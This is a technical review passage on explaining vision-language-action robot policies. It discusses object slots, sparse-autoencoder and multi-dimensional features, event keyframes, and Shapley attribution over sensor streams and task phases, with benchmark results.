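Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) gave the first result on when a network is certain to recover the true objects without labels, in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*. They assume that a smooth, reversible function $f$ renders each image from $K$ hidden vectors $z_1,\dots,z_K$, each describing one object's properties. Because $f$ is reversible, every scene produces a different image.

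Two further assumptions define an object. The first, compositionality, requires each pixel to depend on at most one object. If $I_k(z)$ is the set of pixels that change when the properties of object $k$ change slightly, then

$$I_k(z)\cap I_j(z)=\varnothing\quad\text{for } k\neq j$$

The second, irreducibility, prevents an object from splitting into unrelated parts. Let $J_S$ be the matrix of rates at which the pixels in a set $S$ change with the hidden properties. However the object's pixels are divided into two sets $S_1$ and $S_2$,

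$$\operatorname{rank}(J_{S_1\cup S_2})<\operatorname{rank}(J_{S_1})+\operatorname{rank}(J_{S_2})$$

The rank counts how many independent ways those pixels can change. If a cube can slide in two directions, its left half can change in two ways, its right half in two, and the whole cube also in two. Since 2 is less than 2 + 2, the halves belong together. A cube and a gripper that move separately can change in four ways, which equals 2 + 2, so they are two objects. If the gripper holds the cube rigidly and nothing can alter the grip, the pair can change in only two ways, and by this test they form one object.

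The theorem covers any network that encodes images smoothly and reversibly and whose own decoder is compositional. Each learned slot $\hat z_j$ of such a network satisfies

$$\hat z_j=h_k(z_k)$$

for exactly one true object $k$, where $h_k$ is reversible. The network thus recovers the objects, but in an unknown order and with each object's properties encoded in an unknown way. That is enough for a group Shapley value, which is unaffected by reversible re-encoding inside a group as long as the baseline is re-encoded too. It is not enough to interpret a single number within a slot.

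The theorem allows objects to be correlated, but every combination of their properties must be possible. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) relaxes this by requiring only that the set of possible combinations be convex, meaning that any point between two possible combinations is also possible. Solid objects can violate this condition because they can't overlap. For example, a cube can be at 20 cm with a gripper at 40 cm, or the reverse, but the midpoint of these two combinations would put both at 30 cm.

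Robot images break other assumptions. A cube's shadow makes pixels on the table depend on the cube. If the arm hides the cube completely, moving the cube slightly leaves the image unchanged, so the image no longer determines the scene.

The theorem also does not guarantee that training slot attention will produce a network that meets its conditions, though Brady and colleagues found that existing models came closer to recovering the true objects when they were more nearly reversible and compositional. The theorem does not address whether a policy uses the recovered objects.

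### Results on robot tasks

In *More Structure, Not More Capacity* (July 2026), Li, Chapin and colleagues isolated the effect of the visual input on PickCube, a simulated task in which an arm grasps a red cube and moves it to a target. They trained policies on 1,000 demonstrations, keeping the policy design and the description of the target the same and changing only how the two camera images were represented. In 900 episodes with new cube and target positions, the policy with seven slots per camera succeeded 55.0% of the time, compared with 32.6% for the policy with one global vector per camera and 31.7% for the one with a four-by-four grid of patches.

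More vectors alone therefore did not help, since the small grid had sixteen times as many as the global version. But the small grid had only 16 patch vectors, compared with 196 in the full grid. The policy using the full grid succeeded only 1.0% of the time, but memory limits restricted it to one frame and one action at a time, while the others received five frames and predicted ten actions. How slots compare with a full patch grid under equal conditions remains open.

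Information about the target mattered as much as the slots. Without it, the policy with slots succeeded 31.0% of the time. With exact camera calibration and sharper images, it reached 68.7%. The same design succeeded only 5.3% of the time on StackCube, where the robot must stack one cube on another. In 144 of 200 episodes it never grasped the cube. Li and colleagues attribute this to the arm hiding the cube from one camera while the slots carried no memory between frames.

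Other studies found benefits that depended on the task. *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?* (Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen, 2025) compared SAVi with R3M, an encoder trained on first-person videos of people, which summarises an image in one vector. *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* compared DINOSAUR slots with the DINOv2 patches that DINOSAUR computes them from, on the simulated MetaWorld tasks. *STORM* (Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen, 2026) made the same comparison in familiar scenes. Hanyu and colleagues compared SlotVLA with OpenVLA, which reads 256 patch vectors, on four groups of LIBERO household tasks.

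| Task | Success with slots | Success with the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a cube | 69% | 88% (R3M) |
| Pushing a cube, new distractor colours | 55% | 26% (R3M) |
| Picking up a cube | 56% | 0% (R3M) |
| MetaWorld, familiar scenes | 73% | 74% (DINOv2) |
| MetaWorld, new textures | 48% | 27% (DINOv2) |
| MetaWorld, new distractors | 21% | 39% (DINOv2) |
| LIBERO-Goal | 86% | 77% (OpenVLA) |
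| LIBERO-Object | 91% | 70% (OpenVLA) |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 60% | 72% (OpenVLA) |
| LIBERO-Long | 31% | 56% (OpenVLA) |

Slots did better than the alternatives when colours or textures changed, but worse with new distractors on MetaWorld and on LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Long. In unaltered cube scenes, R3M was better than slots at pushing the cube but worse at picking it up, which it never managed to do. SlotVLA passes only four object slots, plus some vectors for relations between objects, to the part that chooses actions, while scenes in LIBERO-Long contain up to 29 objects.

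Some of these comparisons also differ in training data. SAVi was trained on images of the test tasks, unlike R3M. SlotVLA's slots were trained with labelled boxes and masks, so its results are not evidence that slots discover objects without labels. *Object-Centric Representations Improve Policy Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (Chapin, Dellandrea and colleagues, 2025) reports 70% success for video slots on a physical arm, compared with 50% for the best patch encoder. But the slot module had been trained on robot videos, which may account for part of the gain.

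*STORM* shows that a policy's success depends on how the slots are trained. On MetaWorld, learning slots from scratch on the task's demonstrations reduced success from 73.8% to 69.0% in familiar scenes and from 39.6% to 32.5% in altered ones. The full STORM method, which first links slots to object names and then adapts them to robot images, reached 74.8% in familiar scenes and 52.3% in altered ones.

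STORM also gives the policy the centre of each slot's mask. Without any information from the masks, success in familiar scenes fell from 74.8% to 64.4%, so the slots alone apparently don't describe position well enough for the policy. A researcher who removes the cube's slot from such a policy also has to remove the mask's centre, or the policy will still receive the cube's position.

### Whether the policy computes over objects

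A policy can benefit from slots without reasoning about objects. Slots compress the image and separate out much of the background, which could make learning easier regardless of what the policy computes from them. The Pong agents that received named objects still learned to follow the opponent's paddle. A policy with a perfect slot for the cube could likewise ignore the slot and move to the cube's usual location.

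To show that a policy computes over objects, researchers must remove or swap single slots in the trained policy and watch its actions. The PickCube study, *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features*, *STORM* and *SlotVLA* report success rates and slot masks, but none of them includes this test.

*Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025) trained linear probes to predict the action from one slot at a time. With up to eight slots, the information useful for this prediction was concentrated in a single slot, and with more slots it was in a closely linked pair. New policies had some success when they received only a top-ranked slot, and none when they received any other slot. These results show which slots contain the information needed for the task, but a policy that receives all the slots might use them differently.

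*Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) gives each slot a "causality score", an estimate of the probability that the object is causally relevant to the policy's prediction. It shows these scores for tasks such as lifting a block and pushing a cube. A researcher can test the scores, since removing a high-scoring slot should change the action more than removing a low-scoring one.

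Removing a slot is informative only if the policy has no other source of information about the object. SlotVLA's relation vectors also read the image patches directly, so the cube can still influence the action after its slot is removed. *OA-WAM* (2026) describes a robot model with one slot for each tracked object and 256 image codes. In half of the later training examples, the final action step cannot read the image codes. This encourages the model to rely on slots, but a researcher testing a slot would also need to block the codes during the test.

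### Whether slots are necessary

Some evidence suggests that researchers don't need a slot module. The same-object probe showed that pretrained vision transformers already encode which patches belong to the same object, and segmentation models can supply object masks for grouping a policy's patches.

Researchers can also test for object representations without dividing the input. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) uses two objects, two places and an instruction that names one object. Suppose a bowl is on the left and a cup is on the right, and the instruction asks for the bowl. In a second run, the objects are swapped and the instruction asks for the cup, so the robot reaches left in both runs. The robot's joint readings and the policy's random numbers are also the same in both. The researcher copies activations from the second run into the first.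 If they represent the requested object, the robot should now reach right, where the cup is in the first scene. If they represent the target's location, it should still reach left. The test can therefore distinguish an object from its location, which injecting whole recorded movements could not do.

*CausalWAM* (2026) uses learned routing instead of slots to select image vectors. In most frames, it selects vectors on the object the robot is moving and on that object's destination. On the model's four best simulated tasks, using only the selected vectors preserved most of its success and worked better than using an equal number chosen at random.

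The poor results of policies built on segmentation offer some support for slots. In *STORM*, a policy combining outlines from the segmentation model SAM with DINOv2 features had a 45.8% success rate on familiar MetaWorld tasks, compared with 73.2% for ordinary DINOSAUR slots. The SAM-based policy never succeeded on a physical robot. A similar combination also failed in *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features*, but that test was weak because the policy received no information about where the objects were. Chapin and colleagues add that the outlines were unstable from frame to frame and too slow to compute for real-time control.

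These are objections to using segmentation inside a policy. A researcher who analyses recordings can wait for the outlines and correct them by hand.

The better argument for slots is that they could let a researcher remove all information about one object. Deleting a mug's patches deep inside a transformer can leave information about the mug in other patches. If a policy receives the image only through slots, and each slot contains information about only one object, then deleting the mug's slot removes the mug completely. None of the manipulation studies above demonstrated that slots separate objects this way in a trained policy.

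Slots also exist only in policies built with them. Adding a slot module to π0.5 and retraining it would produce a different policy, and an explanation of the new one might not apply to the original. For existing VLAs, grouping patches by object masks and rendering edited scenes are therefore more practical.

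## Internal features, events in time and whole sensor streams as units

A researcher can explain a policy by looking for recurring patterns in its activations, instead of assigning credit to pieces of the image or joint readings. For example, a pattern that appears whenever the gripper is above an object would recur across scenes and have a readable meaning, wherever the object is in the image.

The simplest internal unit is a single direction in the activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) identified such directions in the feedforward blocks of two VLAs, linked them to how fast and which way the robot moves, and used them to change a robot's behaviour as it ran. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) found that linear methods recover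 action-related properties accurately from π0.5 but poorly from OpenVLA. Linear methods usually require the researcher to name a property in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds patterns without labels.

### How a sparse autoencoder defines a unit

An SAE is a small network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers call these directions features. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, trained SAEs on π0.5 and OpenVLA. If $h$ is a rescaled activation vector, their SAE computes

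$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{TopK}(Wh)\bigr),\qquad \hat h=\sum_i z_i\,d_i$$

Here $W$ is a learned matrix, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $z_i$ is how strongly that feature is active. TopK keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative values to zero. In the vision-language part of π0.5, the SAE kept 100 of 2,048 values. Training adjusts $W$ and the directions to bring $\hat h$ close to $h$.

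A feature's attribution is the effect of removing it. Jin and colleagues edit a feature by multiplying its activity by a number $\alpha$:

$$h'=h+(\alpha-1)\,z_i\,d_i$$

An $\alpha$ of 0 removes the feature, and an $\alpha$ of 2 doubles it. Whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in $h'$. The feature's score is the resulting drop in some output or in the robot's success rate.

In a circuit, the nodes would be features in different layers. An edge from "object between the gripper's fingers" to "close the gripper" would measure how much removing the first feature weakens the second. The experiments below edit features but do not trace such edges.

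### Readable features, many tied to single episodes

Swann and colleagues inspected 120 features, 20 from each of six layers. They counted a feature as interpretable if its activity consistently coincided with a visible state or an event in the robot's movement, and 95 qualified.

A feature can be interpretable and still respond to only one scene in one recording. To separate such memorised features from general ones, the researchers labelled 30 features by hand and trained a classifier on four statistics, including how many episodes a feature appears in and how often it switches on. The classifier labelled 97.4% of features in the vision-language part of π0.5 as memorised in a version fine-tuned on the simulated LIBERO tasks, and 89.2% in a version fine-tuned on DROID, a more varied collection of real-robot recordings.

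These percentages are rough because the labelled set excludes ambiguous features and the classifiers also mark features as memorised if they respond to general but rare events. Each dataset also had its own classifier, which may account for part of the difference between the two figures.

Two of the general features had clear effects on the robot. F128 is active when the hand is above an object it is about to grasp. Adding this feature's direction to the activations throughout an episode made the arm go to the object and hover over it without picking it up. F1902 is active while the arm carries an object and grows stronger near the destination. Adding its direction made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination. The researchers saw each effect in all three tasks they tried.

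Many other features with equally clear activity had little or unpredictable effect when added. A readable feature may therefore track an event without controlling the robot's response to it.

### Features with several dimensions

An SAE feature varies only in strength. That suits a property such as "grasping" but not the position of the hand, which varies in three dimensions. If the activations trace a helix as the hand moves, an SAE tends to cover the helix with several features, each active on one part of the curve. The researcher then has to discover that these features represent parts of the same helix.

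*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), a paper from October, replaces each number with a block of $b$ numbers:

$$\hat h=\sum_g z_g D_g$$

Here $z_g$ is the vector of numbers in block $g$, and $D_g$ is a matrix with one direction for each number. The method keeps or drops each block as a whole, and with $b=1$ it becomes an SAE. The length of $z_g$ shows how strongly the feature is present, and its position within the block shows which version of the feature it is. For example, in the VLA MolmoAct2, one block reflected both how far the gripper was open and which side of the gripper a patch showed, while the SAE had a separate feature for each side.

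The paper also tests whether block features are better than SAE features for controlling a robot. The instruction named one of two objects, and the researchers edited features at the noun's token to redirect the robot to the other object. Over 60 trials, the robot put that other object in a basket 93.3% of the time with block features and 75.0% with SAE features.

The researchers edited about 2.3 blocks or 2.5 SAE features per trial. Each block contains three numbers, so the block edits could change about seven numbers, while the SAE edits could change only two or three. SAEs were better in a test that edited image positions and measured only the next predicted actions. They reproduced 97.3% of the effect of full activation patching in new scenes, compared with 84.6% for standard blocks.

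The researcher also had to specify where in the sequence to make these edits. According to the paper, reliable visual edits over a full episode will require tracking image regions as they move, so the researcher still has to find the object in the patch grid.

A feature's location can also be misleading. One block in π0.5 tracked the hand's position but was active mainly at image positions the policy was not otherwise using. Some vision transformers similarly store global information in background patches.

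### How the choice of positions changes the features

Before training an SAE, a researcher has to decide which vectors to give it. Swann and colleagues averaged all the image and text positions at each time step into one vector. They argued that a time step, with one observation and one action, is the natural unit of robot behaviour. Averaging also reduced storage, since keeping every position would have taken about 3.5 terabytes for a single layer on DROID.

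Grant and colleagues measured what averaging can do to a policy. They trained two kinds of SAE on the 50 positions at which π0.5 prepares its next actions. One kind reconstructed each position separately. The other reconstructed the average of all 50, and the researchers wrote the result back at every position. They then let the robot attempt its tasks with the reconstructed activations, one layer at a time, and repeated the test on four other models:

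| Model | Success without an SAE | SAE on each position | SAE on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |

In π0.5, averaging across positions nearly eliminated success even though the SAE accounted for more than 95% of the variance in its training data. If two positions have values 1 and 3, for example, an SAE may reproduce their average of 2 perfectly. But writing that average back gives both positions the value 2, so the policy loses the difference between its first action and its second.

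Averaging made no difference to SmolVLA, but its test was milder because the researchers could replace only part of its activations, as in the cross-task injections. X-VLA performed better with the average, so the finest division is not always the safest.

The best division can also depend on the type of information: averaging across positions worked better for X-VLA's ordinary activity but much worse for its instruction. Grant and colleagues repeated their filler-instruction experiment on X-VLA, this time adding the difference between the activations for the real instruction and the filler. The robot completed the chosen task in 54 of 90 episodes when the difference passed through an SAE trained on each position, but in only 2 of 90 when it passed through one trained on the average.

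The collapse also depends on overwriting the activations. Writing the SAE's output back as a residual eliminated it in OpenVLA-OFT, probably because a residual preserves the differences between positions that averaging discards. This makes averaged features safer to edit, but they still lack that information. The hovering arm fits this explanation, because Swann and colleagues added the same vector at every position, which left the differences intact.

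Internal features therefore only partly avoid the problem of choosing a unit. Researchers must still decide whether to separate or combine the vectors used to train the SAE, and in a VLA most of these vectors belong to image patches. An SAE trained on averaged vectors cannot distinguish a mug on the left from a mug on the right unless the average preserves that difference. Swann and colleagues partially tested the alternative by keeping each word separate while still averaging the patches within each camera image. They found the resulting features promising but generally less interpretable.

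### Why a single instant is a poor unit

Averaging across positions makes the time step the unit, but neighbouring time steps are hard to separate. If an elbow turns at one radian per second and its sensor reports 50 times per second, successive readings differ by only 0.02 radians. If a policy receives the last ten readings and behaves normally as long as it has any one of them, each reading gets a Shapley value of 1/10. Doubling the sampling rate puts twenty readings in the same period and reduces each one's value to 1/20, although the arm and its behaviour are unchanged.

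Internal features are redundant in the same way. In Grant and colleagues' SAEs, neighbouring time steps shared 61% to 71% of their active features, compared with 12% to 18% for random pairs.

A researcher still cannot safely treat neighbouring steps as identical, because the small differences between them apparently contain information that the policies need. Grant and colleagues also trained SAEs with an added penalty that pushed the features of neighbouring steps together. In π0.5, the average similarity between neighbours rose from 0.857 to 0.997, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. Success fell from 81.3% to 71.5%, and it also fell in the other four models. The researchers tried only one strength of penalty, so a weaker one might do less damage.

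Some policies have a natural minimum unit of time. OpenVLA-OFT receives an observation and carries out eight actions before it receives another. Sensor readings between these points never enter the network, so they cannot have affected its output. Eight actions may cover only part of a grasp, in which case explaining the whole grasp requires a larger unit.

### Finding events in a robot's movement

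Jin and colleagues use the path of the robot's hand to find events. Their method picks the smallest set of moments, called keyframes, such that straight-line motion between consecutive keyframes stays within a chosen distance of the real path at every time step. If the hand moves at a steady speed to a point above a cup, goes straight down and then straight up, the keyframes are the start, the point above the cup, the lowest point and the end. In their simulated tasks, the average number of keyframes per episode ranged from about four to seven.

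They then group the keyframes within each task by camera image, robot state and progress through the episode. A group counts as a recurring event if it appears in at least half of the episodes. Examples include approaching, grasping and releasing an object.

To connect features to events, the researchers compare each feature's activity around a keyframe with three shapes: a brief spike, a step up and a step down. They first subtract the feature's average activity in that window, so a feature that is always strongly active scores low. For comparison, they also ranked features by average activity over the whole task and drew others at random. They removed the chosen features one at a time and let the robot continue to the end of the task. Success rates for three of the layers tested were:

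| Layer | No edit | Event-related feature removed | Highly active feature removed | Random feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 vision-language part, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

In OpenVLA, some influential features could be identified by the timing of their activity but not by its average strength. In π0.5's action expert, timing added nothing, because removing any highly active feature was equally destructive. Removing a single feature from π0.5's vision-language part had little effect.

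The last result seems to conflict with the hovering arm, since F128 is a single feature in the vision-language part of π0.5. Both results could hold if other features carry similar information. Removing F128 would then do little harm, but adding it strongly could still disrupt the policy. An attribution method based on removal would give such a feature a low score.

A feature that scores highly for an event may not be specific to that event. When Jin and colleagues removed event-related features chosen for one task, success on other tasks fell by nearly the same amount, both in OpenVLA and in the action expert. Many of these features probably support movements common to several tasks, so it would be misleading to call one "the feature for grasping the bowl".

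The events depend on the chosen distance limit, since a tighter limit produces more keyframes. The method also misses events that don't change the hand's path, such as an object slipping from the gripper.

Features can sometimes reveal events that the robot's path does not. One block in *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* is active when π0.5 recovers from a missed grasp. The researchers used it to find recoveries in DROID, then trained a new policy that did not learn from those moments, which made up 1.38% of the training tokens.

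They then closed the robot's gripper by hand before it could grasp an object. The new policy took 12.9 seconds on average to reopen it, compared with 3.1 seconds for the unmodified policy and 4.3 seconds for one trained without an equal number of random moments. (These figures are from the paper's results table. In its text, the averages are 14.25 seconds for the new policy and 1.89 seconds for the unmodified one.) Without interference, the new policy still succeeded in all 20 trials. This is good evidence that the feature picked out a real kind of event, although the researchers had to choose how active the feature must be for a moment to count.

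### A whole camera or joint stream

The largest units in common use are whole sensor streams, or modalities, such as a wrist camera, a joint-reading vector or an instruction. The robot's designers have already fixed the boundaries of these streams, and each stream plays the same role in every observation. Kim and Park also divide each stream by task phase, so one unit might be the wrist camera during the first phase.

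Phase boundaries come from abrupt changes in the average action during one successful run. Each boundary is then moved to the nearest moment at which the policy receives a new observation, because its input cannot be changed between observations. The 30 simulated tasks each had three to six phases. With four streams (two cameras, joint readings and the instruction), a five-phase task has 20 units.

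To remove a unit, Kim and Park replace its images with an average image, its joint readings with average readings, or its instruction with an empty one. The replacement lasts for the whole phase. If this sends the robot to the wrong place, the cameras record the scene from there in the next phase, and the policy has to continue from that state. The unit's score depends on whether the run succeeds, so it includes all the later consequences of losing the unit.

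The score is a Shapley value in which $v(S)$ is the probability of success when only the units in $S$ keep their real input. Twenty units have more than a million subsets, so the researchers sampled 128 random orders and added the units one by one in each. This takes 128 × 21 = 2,688 simulated runs for a five-phase task.

In OpenVLA-OFT, the highest-scoring stream changed between neighbouring phases in 25 of the 30 tasks. When tasks shared a scene but had different goals, the instruction mattered most near the beginning, while the wrist camera and joint readings became more important later. This makes sense, since the robot has to know the goal before it can choose a direction. However, the paper does not estimate how often sampling error alone would change the highest-scoring stream, so 25 may be somewhat too high.

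Dividing the task into phases helped only slightly in finding the most important stream overall. When streams were scored without phases, replacing the top-scoring stream lowered success by 91.5 percentage points, compared with 93.1 points for evenly spaced phases and 94.8 points for phases based on changes in action. Phases are mainly useful for showing when a stream matters.

A stream's contribution also depends on what the policy received earlier. For pairs of units with overlapping information, the later unit raised the probability of success by 2.5 percentage points when the earlier unit was intact and by 8.2 points when the earlier unit was missing. Kim and Park selected these pairs because their first measurements showed overlap, so part of the difference comes from the selection. When they measured a smaller set again, it still showed overlap on average, but less consistently.

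The phase boundaries are a weaker part of the method. They stay at the same time steps in every run, even when a replacement slows the robot down. A robot that loses its wrist camera early may still be reaching when the carrying phase is set to begin. Its later inputs then count toward the wrong phase. This error is most likely in runs where the replacement had a large effect.

A high score for the wrist camera also doesn't show whether the robot needed to see the cup, the table edge or its own fingers. To find out, a researcher could divide each camera stream by object. With ten objects per camera and five phases, there would be 110 units, and the same procedure would take 14,208 runs per task, plus the work of outlining the objects.
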